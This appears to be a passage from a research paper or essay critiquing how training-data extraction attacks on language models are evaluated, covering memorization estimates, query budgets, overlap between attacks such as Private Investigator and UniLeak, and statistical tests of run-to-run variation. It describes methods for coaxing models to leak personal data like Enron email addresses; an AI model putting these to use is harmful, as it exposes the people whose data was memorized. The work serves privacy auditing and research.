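In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tried to estimate how much memorized text a model would produce if they could query it forever. They first considered mark and recapture, a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake. A biologist catches, marks and releases N fish, later catches K fish, and finds that L of them are marked. The estimated population is NK/L. If the biologist marks 100 fish and 10 of the next 50 caught are marked, the estimate is 500.

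The method assumes that every memorized string is equally likely to appear in a sample. But a model produces some memorized strings far more often than others, and these turn up in both samples. This makes L too large and the estimate too small.

The researchers instead used Good-Turing to simulate extraction one step at a time. The estimator gives the probability that the next memorized string is new and the probability that it repeats each of those already seen. A program draws an outcome at random from these probabilities, updates the counts as if the model had produced it, and repeats the process. After many steps, the simulation gives a predicted number of distinct strings. Good-Turing estimates for rare events are noisy, so they also smoothed the estimates.

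For GPT-Neo 6B, the first billion tokens gave an estimate of 3.56 million distinct strings. The researchers then generated about 500 times as much text and found over 30 million, more than eight times the estimate. They had presented the estimate as a lower bound, which it was, but it was of little use for judging the total. Three other estimators from ecology did worse, giving between 2.3 and 2.5 million.

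The estimates also put models in the wrong order. Using the first billion tokens, all four methods gave a higher estimate for Pythia 1.4B than for GPT-Neo 6B, although GPT-Neo had memorized more. Comparing lower bounds can therefore rank two models, or two attacks, incorrectly even when both bounds are correct.

No estimator can fully solve this problem, because a small sample contains almost no information about very rare items. Suppose attack B could also reach a million items that each have a probability of one in a billion per generation. After 1,000 generations, it would have found one of them on average. The results would look almost the same whether or not the other 999,999 existed.

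For ChatGPT, the same method gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million strings, which Nasr and colleagues called "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". The GPT-Neo estimate stabilized only after 500 million extracted examples. They had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT, and 93% of those had appeared just once. They preferred to compare ChatGPT's curve with GPT-Neo's. If the two had a similar shape, the total would be closer to hundreds of millions of strings.

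Researchers have since applied the idea to other questions about language models, but they seem to have rarely used it to compare extraction attacks. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems and other pieces of knowledge a model can output but hasn't yet. It predicts how many new items will appear in a given number of further queries, a more modest goal than estimating a total. *Forking* uses a Good-Turing estimate of how often text continues in a way that doesn't appear in the model's training data, and again the estimate was too low.

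In comparisons of attacks, the estimator is probably most useful for short extrapolations, such as judging whether the ranking would hold if the query budget doubled. For much larger budgets, there is no good substitute for running the attacks longer.

### What an equal budget equalises

Two attacks that generate the same number of texts can use very different numbers of tokens. An attack that samples 256 tokens per text uses four times as many as one that samples 64. Keum and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing both the number of texts and their length.

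Other papers measure the attack budget in different units. *Spore* (2026) reports the expected number of queries and the tokens used in a complete attack. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning*, report one genuine piece of personal information for every two queries, at $0.012 each. *MGE* (2026), which describes an attack on image generators, counts distinct training images recovered per minute, including the time the attack spends steering the generator. Attacks can rank differently by time than by queries. For example, if steering doubles the number of images recovered per query but triples the time each query takes, the steered attack recovers fewer images per minute.

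Extra queries to the target are easy to overlook when they come before the main attack. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) describes UniLeak, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to make personal information more likely in its output. UniLeak first generates 200,000 texts with the target model to learn the vector. It then generates 200,000 more, and only items in this second batch count towards its score. The baselines get 200,000 texts in total.

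Sampling from the start token recovered 2,428 email addresses from GPT-Neo fine-tuned on Enron, and 2,442 with UniLeak. A second batch of 200,000 generations without UniLeak would very likely have added far more than 14, since each additional 200,000 texts in *Private Investigator*'s million-generation test added about 370 new addresses on average. On Phi-2, UniLeak's gain was much larger, from 4,841 to 6,542, and doubling the baseline's budget might not have matched it.

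Marchyok and colleagues also tried learning the vector from fewer texts. On Phi-2 fine-tuned on TREC, this cut the count from 846 to 820, below the 835 the baseline found without UniLeak. So the first batch should count toward the attack's query budget. A fairer comparison would give the baseline 400,000 generations and credit UniLeak with everything found in either batch, since an attacker would keep both.

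They assume the attacker has downloaded the model and can query it without limit. 200,000 generations is then only a convenient stopping point, and computing time is a more natural budget.

An attacker's scarcest resource may be the effort needed to check the output. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B 5,000 times per run with phrases such as "please send an email to". An average run produced 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were in the Enron emails the model was trained on. A few of the others may have come from other parts of the training data, which the researchers did not search. An attacker would have to check about 60 candidates to find each Enron address. When the researchers prompted GPT-J 6B with a blank email header, an average run produced 4,963 candidates, of which 374 were in the Enron emails, or about 13 candidates for each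 Enron address.

Researchers who hold the training data can ignore the effort of checking texts. In the GPT-2 attack, Carlini and colleagues could check only 1,800 of their 600,000 texts, which limited the result much more than the number of queries did.

For the same reason, targeted attacks often have a second budget that limits how many candidate suffixes the attacker may submit. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, the attacker may submit one of 20 candidates for each prefix, and most of the elaborate selection methods did about as well as choosing the most probable candidate.

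### The search on the surrogate model

To find good prompts, *Private Investigator* first generates 200 texts on the surrogate model for every token in the vocabulary, which is roughly ten million texts for GPT-Neo's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It then generates 2,000 texts for each of the best 1% of tokens, which adds another million. The search therefore produces about 55 times as many texts as the 200,000 that the attack separately requests from the target.

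Keum and colleagues leave the search out of the budget because they assume an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries to the target but can query public models without limit. This assumption is realistic for a hosted service, which may charge for each query, cap the number per user or detect unusual traffic. None of this applies to a small model on the attacker's own machine. The search uses the public GPT-Neo and doesn't depend on the target, so the attacker can also reuse the prompts from one search on all eight models in the study.

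How much the search matters also depends on the size of the target, because computing time per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Here is the cost of one search compared with the cost of the 200,000 target generations:

| Target | Parameters | Cost of search relative to target generations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 55 times |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 2.6 times |
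| A larger model | 70 billion | 0.1 times |

The argument for counting the prompt search toward the budget is strongest when an auditor is testing her own model. She can query it as often as she likes, so her limit is computing time, and she needs to know whether a prompt search is a better use of that time than running a simpler attack for longer.

For GPT-Neo on Enron, Pre's search clearly isn't worth the generations it uses. Pre leads Top-K by 36 addresses at 200,000 generations. If Top-K kept finding new addresses at about the rate Pre averaged in its extended run, it would need about 20,000 more generations to catch up, which is a tenth of the original budget and less than a five-hundredth of the generations used in the search. Even divided across eight models, the search would use far more generations per model than the longer Top-K run.

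The threat model also doesn't justify leaving out the apparently full-length runs in which Keum and colleagues tuned the temperature and the selection constant. The target models generated the text in those runs, so an outside attacker would have to use part of the same limited query budget to get it.

A comparison can serve both kinds of reader by plotting the distinct count against the number of target generations and, separately, against total computing time, including the search. If the same attack leads on both plots, its lead doesn't depend on how the search is counted.

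## Overlap between attacks and items that only one attack finds

Two attacks with the same query budget may recover different items even when they find nearly the same number of distinct items. On GPT-Neo fine-tuned on Enron, Pre found 2,513 email addresses and Top-K found 2,477, but only 1,878 addresses appear in both sets. Two runs of the same attack also find different items, so this partial overlap is not enough to conclude that the two attacks reach different parts of the training data and that an auditor should therefore run both. To draw that conclusion, a researcher has to know how much two runs of one attack would differ.

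### Measuring overlap

The overlap between two attacks is the set of items that both recover. Exclusive items are those that one attack recovers and none of the attacks in the comparison with it do. Pre has 635 exclusive addresses against Top-K, and Top-K has 599 against Pre. The union contains every item that at least one attack found, which here is 3,112 addresses. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the size of the union:

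J = shared / union = 1,878 / 3,112 = 60%

It is 100% if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The number of items that only one attack finds depends on which other attacks it is compared with. When Keum and colleagues include the empty-prompt attack, the number of addresses found only by Pre falls from 635 to 534, because the empty prompt also found 101 of them.

When only two attacks are compared, their exclusive counts provide no more evidence of which is better than their totals do. Pre has 36 more exclusive addresses than Top-K because it found 36 more addresses in total.

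The Jaccard index is hard to interpret when one attack finds far more than the other. Pre found 2,513 addresses and the empty-prompt attack found 1,393, so their Jaccard index couldn't be higher than 1,393/2,513, or 55%. Pre found 84% of the addresses that the empty-prompt attack found, even though their actual index of 43% looks low.

### What two runs of the same attack would share

Keum and colleagues ask whether their attack finds more items "on top of" those the baselines find, or a different set. They count the items that Pre, Top-K and the empty prompt share, and conclude from the items that only one attack finds that their attack is "effectively exploring different regions of the training data". This follows only if a second run of Top-K would have found mostly the same items as the first.

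Two runs of the same attack can find different items even when they use the same prompts and can reach the same data. Suppose an attack can reach 4,000 items and has a 50% chance of finding each one in any given run. Two runs will each find about 2,000 items, but only about 1,000 of these will be found by both. Each run will then have about 1,000 items that the other missed, and the Jaccard index will be about 33%.

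More generally, let q_i be the chance that a run finds item i. Two independent runs both find it with probability q_i², and the first finds it while the second misses it with probability q_i(1 − q_i). Adding up over all items gives the expected results:

- shared items: Σᵢ q_i²
- exclusive items in each run: Σᵢ q_i(1 − q_i)

An item contributes most to the exclusive count when the attack has a 50% chance of finding it (q_i = 50%), and almost nothing when the attack nearly always finds or nearly always misses it.

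The overlap between two runs therefore depends heavily on the query budget. Take attack B from the earlier example, which can reach 1,000 items and finds each one with a probability of 0.0005 per generation. Two runs of it would compare as follows:

| Generations per run | Found in each run | Shared | Exclusive to each run | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 2 | 46 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 394 | 155 | 239 | 24.5% |
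| 10,000 | 993 | 987 | 7 | 98.7% |

A researcher needs a rerun baseline to interpret the Jaccard index between two attacks, because no fixed value separates similar attacks from different ones. The baseline is the overlap between two runs of the same attack that differ only in their random draws. These runs need the same query budget as those in the main comparison.

If an attack's prompts don't depend on earlier results, its growth curve already contains this baseline. Two runs of n generations amount to one run of 2n generations, so the second run's exclusive items are exactly what the attack would gain by doubling its budget:

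Σᵢ q_i(1 − q_i) = E[D(2n)] − E[D(n)]

If an attack is still finding many new items, two runs of it will each find many that the other misses. A researcher who has saved the generations from a run can split them at random into two halves and compare what each half found. This gives a baseline for the overlap between two runs at half the budget, without more queries.

### Separating a difference between attacks from chance

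Now let r_i be the chance that a run of a different attack finds item i. The expected number of items that exactly one of the two attacks finds is the sum of q_i(1 − r_i) + r_i(1 − q_i), which can be rearranged as

Σᵢ q_i(1 − q_i) + Σᵢ r_i(1 − r_i) + Σᵢ (q_i − r_i)²

The first two sums are the rerun baselines of the two attacks. Only the last sum reflects a difference between them, and it is zero if, for each item, both attacks have the same chance of finding it.

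To estimate that last sum, a researcher needs two runs of each attack. Suppose two runs of attack A each find 1,000 items that the other misses, and so do two runs of attack B. A run of A and a run of B each find 1,400 items that the other misses, for a total of 2,800. Chance is expected to account for 2,000 of these, which leaves 800 for the difference between the attacks.

This could mean that there are 800 items that one attack always finds and the other never finds. It could equally mean that there are 3,200 items that each have a 75% chance of being found by one attack and a 25% chance of being found by the other. In that case, the weaker attack would probably find most of them too if it ran for longer.

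### The Private Investigator figures

Keum and colleagues didn't publish a comparison between two identical runs. They did publish the overlap between Pre and Fine, the two variants of their own attack, for GPT-Neo fine-tuned on Enron. The two differ only in the surrogate that selected their prompts. The overlap between Pre and Top-K is not stated as such, but it follows from adding up the regions of their three-way diagrams. Here are the two comparisons side by side:

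| Items | Pre compared with | Shared | Only Pre | Only the other | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | Top-K | 1,878 | 635 | 599 | 60.3% |
| Email addresses | Fine | 1,884 | 629 | 587 | 60.8% |
| Phone numbers | Top-K | 1,560 | 448 | 386 | 65.2% |
| Phone numbers | Fine | 1,568 | 440 | 392 | 65.3% |
| Names | Top-K | 18,906 | 5,684 | 5,453 | 62.9% |
| Names | Fine | 19,072 | 5,518 | 5,544 | 63.3% |

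Pre shares about as many items with Top-K, a different attack that uses no prompt, as with Fine, the other variant of the same attack. It found 635 addresses that Top-K missed and 629 that Fine missed, so if the first count shows that Pre explores different regions from Top-K, the second shows the same for Fine. Keum and colleagues suggest that the two variants do explore different regions, and recommend studying whether they complement each other. A simpler explanation is that any two runs with this budget would differ by about this much.

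The table can't prove that explanation, because Fine uses different prompts from Pre and so isn't a pure rerun of it. Two runs of Pre with the same settings might share more than 1,884 addresses. If so, Fine and Top-K would both differ from Pre by more than chance, and the similar size of those differences would be a coincidence.

The growth curve gives a rough estimate of how many exclusive addresses would appear if Pre were simply run again. In the extended experiment described earlier, Pre went from 2,513 addresses at 200,000 generations to about 4,000 at one million. The first doubling of the budget added about 560 addresses if the count rose by the same percentage with each doubling, or about 640 if it rose by the same number. Two identical runs of Pre would then each have roughly 560 to 640 exclusive addresses, compared with the 635 that Pre has against Top-K.

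This estimate is uncertain because the curve could have a different shape and the 4,000 figure is approximate. Pre also adjusts its choice of prompts during a run, so two short runs are not quite equivalent to one long run. Even so, growth at a constant rate would have added about 370 addresses per 200,000 generations, and the actual curve was steeper at the start. So more than half of Pre's exclusive addresses, and possibly all of them, could be due to chance.

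### Attacks that start without a prompt

Top-K and the empty-prompt attack offer another check. Both start without a prompt, so if prompts determine which items an attack reaches, these two should resemble each other more than either resembles Pre. These are the Jaccard indices for Enron email addresses, again calculated from the diagrams of Keum and colleagues:

| Target | Pre and Top-K | Pre and empty prompt | Top-K and empty prompt |
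|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-Neo | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| OpenELM | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Phi-2 | 57% | 58% | 57% |

The two attacks without prompts do not have the highest overlap on any of the four models. On GPT-Neo and OpenELM, the empty prompt found far fewer addresses than the other attacks, which lowers its overlap indices. On Phi-2, the counts are closer, and all three pairs of attacks overlap about equally.

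One plausible reason is that Pre's prompts are only one token long. A token such as "lobbyist" or "courthouse" may influence the first sentence, but the model then writes up to 256 more tokens, and most of the variety probably comes from sampling. However, the unexplained difference between the two baselines' counts suggests that their implementations differ, so they aren't a clean test either.

### Do the exclusive items differ in kind?

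If the same attack is run twice, the items that only the first run finds should be similar in kind, on average, to those that only the second finds. If the items exclusive to each of two attacks consistently differed in kind, that would therefore be evidence that the attacks work differently, even without a rerun. Keum and colleagues looked for such differences in several ways.

They report that Pre is better at finding rarely repeated items. On GPT-Neo fine-tuned on TREC, 16 of the email addresses and phone numbers that only Pre found occurred just once in the training data, against 12 for Top-K and 4 for the empty prompt. But such items made up a similar share of each attack's exclusive items, at 16% for Pre (16 of 101), 17% for Top-K (12 of 71) and 14% for the empty prompt (4 of 29). Pre found more rare items only because it found more exclusive items overall.

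Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. Phone numbers that only Pre found had a lower average perplexity than those that only the baselines found, 77 against 117 on TREC. However, Pre alone found just 18 phone numbers on TREC, and for Enron email addresses, Pre's exclusive finds had a slightly higher average perplexity than the baselines'.

Their most elaborate test concerns context. For each item that only Pre found, they compared the model's internal state just before it generated the item with its state at the same point in the training text. They did the same for items that only the baselines found. For email addresses from GPT-Neo on Enron, the average similarity was 0.91 for Pre and 0.87 for the baselines. Pre scored higher in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and kind of item.

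By their description, though, both comparisons use the training text around Pre's exclusive items. The words that lead a model to write one person's address should resemble the training text around that address more than the words that lead it to write another person's address do. Two runs of Top-K would probably show the same pattern, so this test needs a rerun baseline as well.

The evidence for a difference is much stronger on Phi-2, where Pre finds 2,135 Enron addresses that Top-K misses and Top-K finds 881 that Pre misses. Two runs of the same attack should each find about the same number of addresses that the other misses, and this symmetry is also the basis of a significance test. Pre clearly does better than Top-K on Phi-2, but we can't tell from this imbalance whether it reaches different data or finds the same data faster.

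### Unions and the query budget

Keum and colleagues suggest that if their attack finds a different set of items, auditors should use it alongside the baselines. Together, Pre, Top-K and the empty prompt found 3,250 Enron addresses on GPT-Neo, 737 more than Pre alone. But the three attacks used 600,000 generations in total, compared with 200,000 for Pre alone.

An auditor who has already run Pre and can afford another 200,000 generations has several options, including running Pre again:

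| Second run | New email addresses |
|---|---|
| Top-K | 599 |
| Fine | 587 |
| Empty prompt | 221 |
| Pre again (estimated from its growth curve) | about 560–640 |

On these figures, Top-K, Fine and a longer run of Pre perform about equally well, while the empty prompt is clearly worse. If Pre's count had grown at a constant rate after the first 200,000 generations, Pre alone would have found about 3,260 addresses in 600,000 generations. Since growth was faster at the start, the total was probably higher, perhaps around 3,500. Running Pre for three times as long would therefore have done at least about as well as combining the three attacks.

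Combining attacks can still help when they reach different items. Suppose attack C can reach 1,000 items, each with a probability of 0.0005 per generation, and attack D can reach a different 1,000 with the same probability. With 2,000 generations, either attack alone finds about 632 items. Splitting the generations equally between them finds about 394 items from each, for a total of about 787. If C and D reached the same 1,000 items, splitting the generations would still find only about 632.

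To test whether two attacks complement each other, a researcher can compare the union of their results at half the budget each with the results of either attack alone at the full budget. This requires no new queries if she saved the generations in order, because she can take the first 100,000 from each attack and count the distinct items.

### Composite extraction and churn

The same question applies to targeted attacks that try several prompts or models for each passage, which More and colleagues call composite extraction. A passage counts as extracted if at least one combination of prompt and model reproduces it, so the composite rate is the size of the union of the passages extracted by each combination, divided by the number of passages tested.

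The composite rate exceeds the best single rate because of an effect called churn. Using a longer prompt, a larger model or a later checkpoint (a copy saved later in training) usually extracts more passages overall but misses some that the weaker choice extracts.

They tested this on 100,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models. They varied the prompt length from 50 to 500 tokens, the model size from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, and the checkpoint from step 100,000 to step 140,000. All the sequences came from the first 100,000 training steps, so every checkpoint had been trained on all of them.

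Combining prompt lengths extracted over 20% more than using a single length. Combining checkpoints raised the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of a single checkpoint, and combining all three kinds of variation roughly doubled the rate. Most passages that any model size extracted were extractable with all five, but every size also extracted some that no other size did. Leaving out the largest model barely lowered the combined rate.

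In a separate test, More and colleagues cut off 2,000 training texts just before a piece of personal information. The best single model produced the correct item within 100 tokens in 22.16% of cases. Combining model sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33.07%.

Some of the larger ratios compare the union with a weak baseline. In an early version of their study, which used 500-token completions, More and colleagues report a rate of 0.23% for Pythia 1.4B with a 100-token prompt. Combining the results from all nine pairings of three model sizes and three prompt lengths gave 0.75%, more than three times as much. But the 0.23% comes from the smallest model and the shortest prompt, so part of the gain comes from using a larger model and a longer prompt, which would have raised the rate without any combining.

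### Would repeating the same prompt do as well?

The meaning of these gains depends on the models' decoding rule, which More and colleagues don't state. Greedy decoding is the most likely choice, since Hayes and colleagues note that it is the most common one in tests of this kind.

If the models decoded greedily, repeating a prompt would give the same output apart from rounding differences. The overlap between reruns would then be close to 100%, and the extra passages would come from changing the prompt or model. But some of these changes may have done little more than vary the output as random sampling would. In one experiment, More and colleagues put random numbers or letters in front of the prompt, which lowered the extraction rate for each prompt but extracted some new passages. A meaningless prefix slightly alters every token's probability, so when two tokens are almost equally likely,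 it can change which one the model picks, much as sampling would.

If the models sampled at random, part of the churn is ordinary variation between runs. For the personal information, the average success rate of 22.16% isn't enough to determine how large that part is. If every item had that chance on each query, nine queries to one model would recover about 90% of them. If the model always produced some items and never produced the rest, nine queries would still recover only 22.16%. The 33.07% from combining checkpoints lies between these extremes, so repeated sampling from a single checkpoint could have recovered either more or less than that.

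Two invented passages show how changing the prompt compares with repeating it when the attacker has ten sampled queries:

| Extraction probability per query | One query with each of ten prompts | Ten queries with one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% with every prompt | 65% | 65% |
| 40% with one prompt, 0 with the other nine | 40% | 99% with the right prompt, otherwise 0 |

For the passage with a 10% chance of extraction under every prompt, composite extraction seems to raise the success rate from 10% to 65%, but using different prompts contributes nothing to that increase. Using different prompts matters a great deal for the other passage, because an attacker who doesn't know which prompt works would usually pick one that doesn't.

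It is also uncertain whether ten sampled queries would recover more than ten greedy ones. A single sampled query tends to recover less than a greedy one, so ten samples from one prompt might recover less than ten different prompts decoded greedily. A lower temperature, or one greedy query followed by nine samples, might recover more.

More and colleagues compare strategies that use equal amounts of compute, measured relative to one query to Pythia 1.4B with a 100-token prompt. They assume that compute grows in proportion to model size and with the square of the prompt length, so a 200-token prompt takes four times as much. At every compute budget, the best combination of less compute-intensive attacks extracted more than devoting as much of the budget as possible to the most intensive one.

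This comparison is better evidence for composite attacks than one that ignores computation, but it probably favours them. The researchers searched all combinations for the one with the highest extraction rate, apparently on the same passages they used to score it, and an attacker wouldn't know the best combination in advance. They also estimated computation by squaring the prompt length, which overstates how much the strongest attacks need, because computing time grows roughly in proportion to length for prompts of a few hundred tokens. None of the strategies they compared uses the computing budget to sample repeatedly from one prompt.

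In an earlier version of the paper, More and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs more generations and has to verify more output. An attacker who repeats one prompt has to do the same extra work, so repeated sampling is the natural comparison. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) already reports a suitable figure, the share of prompts for which at least one of ten generations contains a long match with the training data.

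For the Pythia models, a researcher could make the comparison without sampling. She would first calculate the probability p_j of extracting each passage with each prompt j. The probability of extracting the passage at least once is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀) for one query with each of ten prompts, and 1 − (1 − p_j)¹⁰ for ten queries with the same prompt. Averaging each expression over all the passages gives each strategy's expected extraction rate for ten queries, with no variation between runs.

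## Variation between runs and tests of a difference

A researcher can't calculate the expected count for an untargeted attack from extraction probabilities, so she has to run the attack and count. The count will differ from run to run. Whether a lead of 36 email addresses is meaningful depends on how much the count usually varies.

### How much a distinct count varies

As before, let q_i be the chance that a run finds item i. Score the item 1 if the run finds it and 0 if not. The variance of this score, its average squared distance from the mean, is q_i(1 − q_i). If the attack finds or misses each item independently of the others, the variances add up, and the distinct count D has variance

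Var(D) = Σᵢ q_i(1 − q_i)

This sum is also the expected number of items that one run of the attack finds and a second, identical run misses. The observed number is therefore an estimate of the count's variance, and its square root is an estimate of the standard deviation.

For attack B from the earlier examples, a second run of 1,000 generations would miss 239 of the first run's 394 items, so the standard deviation of the count is about 15. With 10,000 generations, it would miss 7 of 993, and the standard deviation is below 3. The count varies less between runs as the attack extracts more of the items it can reach.

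For Pre on GPT-Neo and Enron, the growth curve suggested that each of two identical runs would extract roughly 560 to 640 email addresses that the other did not. That gives a standard deviation of about 25 in each run's total count, or 1% of it. The difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of a single run, so its standard deviation is about 35, which is close to Pre's lead of 36 over Top-K.

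### McNemar's test

A standard test for paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, follows the same reasoning. Items that both attacks found, or both missed, don't affect the difference between the totals. Let b be the number of items that only the first attack found and c the number that only the second found. If both attacks have the same chance of finding each item, an item that exactly one of them found is equally likely to belong to either, like the result of a fair coin toss. In b + c tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test statistic is therefore

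z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By chance alone, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

Keum and colleagues report no significance tests. The z values below are a calculation from their published overlap diagrams, not a result of theirs. They compare Pre with Top-K on GPT-Neo fine-tuned on Enron:

| Items | Only Pre | Only Top-K | Difference | √(b + c) | z | Chance of a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
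| Email addresses | 635 | 599 | 36 | 35.1 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Phone numbers | 448 | 386 | 62 | 28.9 | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| Names | 5,684 | 5,453 | 231 | 105.5 | 2.2 | 2.9% |

Two runs of the same attack would often differ by 36 email addresses. The leads in phone numbers and names narrowly pass the usual 5% threshold. However, three tests at that threshold have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 1.7%, and neither lead passes. Even if the lead in names is real, it could come from lucky guesses, as discussed earlier.

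On Phi-2, by contrast, Pre alone extracted 2,135 email addresses and Top-K alone extracted 881. This gives a z of about 23, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in sampling.

McNemar's test can be too cautious when two attacks find different items. Suppose attack A always finds the same 600 items and attack B always finds the same 560 others. Rerunning them changes nothing, so A's lead of 40 on this model is certain, yet z is only 1.2. The test is suited to judging whether A would also lead on a fresh sample of similar items, which is often what a researcher wants to know about a targeted attack tested on a few thousand passages.

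### Items that arrive together

The variance formula assumes that finding one item doesn't make an attack more likely to find another. Emails violate this assumption. If a model has memorized a header with twelve recipients as one block, a run finds either all twelve addresses or none.

If items always come in blocks of m, the count changes in steps of m and its variance is m times as large. With blocks of four, the three z values would halve to about 0.5, 1.1 and 1.1. Even much milder clustering would matter, since z falls below 1.96 with a 20% increase in variance for phone numbers and a 25% increase for names.

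The UniLeak study gives some idea of how strong the clustering is. Marchyok and colleagues, who include several of the *Private Investigator* researchers, ran three of the same attacks again on GPT-Neo and Phi-2. These are the Enron counts from 2025, with Pre representing *Private Investigator*, followed by those from 2026:

| Target and items | Empty prompt | Top-K | *Private Investigator* |
|---|---|---|---|
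| GPT-Neo, emails | 1,393 → 1,392 | 2,477 → 2,428 | 2,513 → 2,363 |
| GPT-Neo, phones | 1,741 → 1,775 | 1,946 → 1,957 | 2,008 → 2,040 |
| Phi-2, emails | 5,119 → 5,100 | 4,825 → 4,841 | 6,079 → 6,666 |
| Phi-2, phones | 2,323 → 2,329 | 2,320 → 2,299 | 2,954 → 2,849 |

For the two attacks without prompts, the largest of the eight changes is 49 and a typical one is about 24. If items were independent, two runs of Top-K on GPT-Neo would typically differ by roughly 35 email addresses or 29 phone numbers. If items came in blocks of four, the difference would be twice as large. So clustering seems mild for these attacks. Eight numbers are limited evidence, but any other difference between the two studies would tend to make the changes larger.

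The counts of names are less useful for this purpose. They fell by 11% to 25% for every attack, probably because the researchers changed a setting such as the temperature.

*Private Investigator* varied far more than the other two attacks. Its email count fell by 150 on GPT-Neo and rose by 587 on Phi-2. On GPT-Neo, it had led Top-K by 36 addresses and now trails by 65.

### Why one run is not enough

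A researcher with only one run might try to estimate the variation by bootstrapping, which involves drawing many new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each. This works well for an average but not for a distinct count.

A resample of 200,000 generations leaves out about 37% of the original generations and includes others more than once. Repeating a generation adds no new items, but omitting one removes every item that appeared only there. An item that appeared in one generation will be in 63% of resamples, and an item that appeared in two will be in 86%. If an attack found 1,000 items, 400 of them once, 200 twice and the rest many times, the average resample would contain about 826. No resample can contain more than 1,000, so a confidence interval based on the resamples could lie entirely below the observed count.

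If the generations are independent, the saved texts give a cautious estimate of the variance of the distinct count. For each generation j, the researcher counts the number u_j of items that appear in that generation and no other, then sums the squares u_j². By the Efron–Stein inequality, this sum is on average at least as large as the variance. A text with one such item adds 1 to the sum, and a header with ten adds 100, so the estimate takes clustering into account.

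This doesn't work for *Private Investigator*, because its choice of prompts depends on earlier results. Its score for prompt x before each round is

S(x) = √(ln N / n_x) − 4 × PPL(x)

N is the number of rounds so far, and n_x is the number in which the attack used prompt x. PPL(x) is the average perplexity of the items the prompt has produced, rescaled so that the best prompt gets 0 and the worst gets 1. In a run of 100 rounds, the first term is at most 2.15 for a prompt used once. The worst prompt therefore scores at most −1.85, while the best always scores above zero. If the items in a prompt's first 2,000 texts happen to have unusually high perplexity, the attack may never use that prompt again.

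Luck in one early round can therefore change the rest of the run, so the 100 rounds aren't independent measurements. They also aren't comparable, because later rounds find fewer new items. Full runs with separate random draws are independent, and the variation between their results includes the effects of clustering and adaptive choices without any assumption about either.

### How many runs a small gap needs

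Suppose Pre really does find 36 more addresses than Top-K on average, and both counts have a standard deviation of 25. A single run of each would still put Top-K ahead about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × (s_A² + s_B²) / d²

runs of each attack, where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of their counts. (The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.) For a gap of 36 this gives:

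| Standard deviation, Pre | Standard deviation, Top-K | Runs of each attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 31 |
| 100 | 25 | 65 |

The top row assumes independent items, and the middle row assumes clustering that makes the variance four times as large. The bottom row uses a standard deviation of roughly 100, estimated from the gap of 150 between the two published email counts for *Private Investigator*. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two values, and the researchers may have changed the attack between the two counts.

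Eight runs of each attack would take 3.2 million generations, less than a third of what one prompt search uses. If the variation comes from the search, the researcher would have to repeat the search too, and 65 searches would take about 700 million generations. Few auditors would run that many generations to confirm a lead of 1.5%, and calling the result a tie would be reasonable. A researcher planning an experiment should set d to the smallest lead that would matter in practice, because an observed lead may be mostly luck.

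Few extraction studies report repeated runs. One exception is Makhlouf and colleagues, whose count of 374 Enron addresses is an average over three seeds. Three runs give a more reliable average than one, but they are too few to estimate the spread well. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

Mao and colleagues ran their attack on the DNA model 304 times, but they pooled the runs to find as many sequences as possible. The pooled runs produced 85 matches, about one for every three or four runs. Comparing two such attacks with one run each would therefore often give a count of zero for both.

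### Layers of randomness

Sampling is only one source of variation in a published count. For an attack on a fine-tuned model, there are at least four:

- **Sampling:** the same prompts produce different texts from the same model.
- **Prompt search:** a new search on the surrogate selects different prompts.
- **Fine-tuning:** a new seed changes the order of the training examples, and so what the model memorizes.
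- **Data:** another company's emails contain different items, in different contexts.

If a researcher repeats only the sampling, the results support a claim only about that set of prompts on that model. To claim that one method of finding prompts is better than another, the researcher also has to repeat the search.

In *Private Investigator*, the search first evaluates each token using only 200 texts, so chance affects which tokens pass to the next stage. It then picks prompts largely by how much they differ from those already chosen, so a different first prompt can change the other nineteen. This may explain why the attack's counts changed so much between the two studies, although a change of surrogate or settings could also explain it.

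Researchers have measured these effects more carefully for membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) builds several instances of the same attack from the same auxiliary data. The instances identify different training samples, whereas an attack with no random component gives the same answers every time. Combining the instances' results finds more training samples but also wrongly flags more samples from outside the training data.

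Retraining the target model can also change an attack's answers. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applies an attack called LiRA, which compares the target with many reference models, to models similar to GPT-2. The researchers repeated one experiment 16 times with different seeds, training a new target and 128 new reference models each time. For a model with 140 million parameters, they estimated the probability that the attack would identify each training text correctly. This probability had an average standard deviation of 0.143, and its mean was close to 0.5 for many texts, so a new training seed could reverse the attack's decision about them. The overall score did not show that many individual decisions were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

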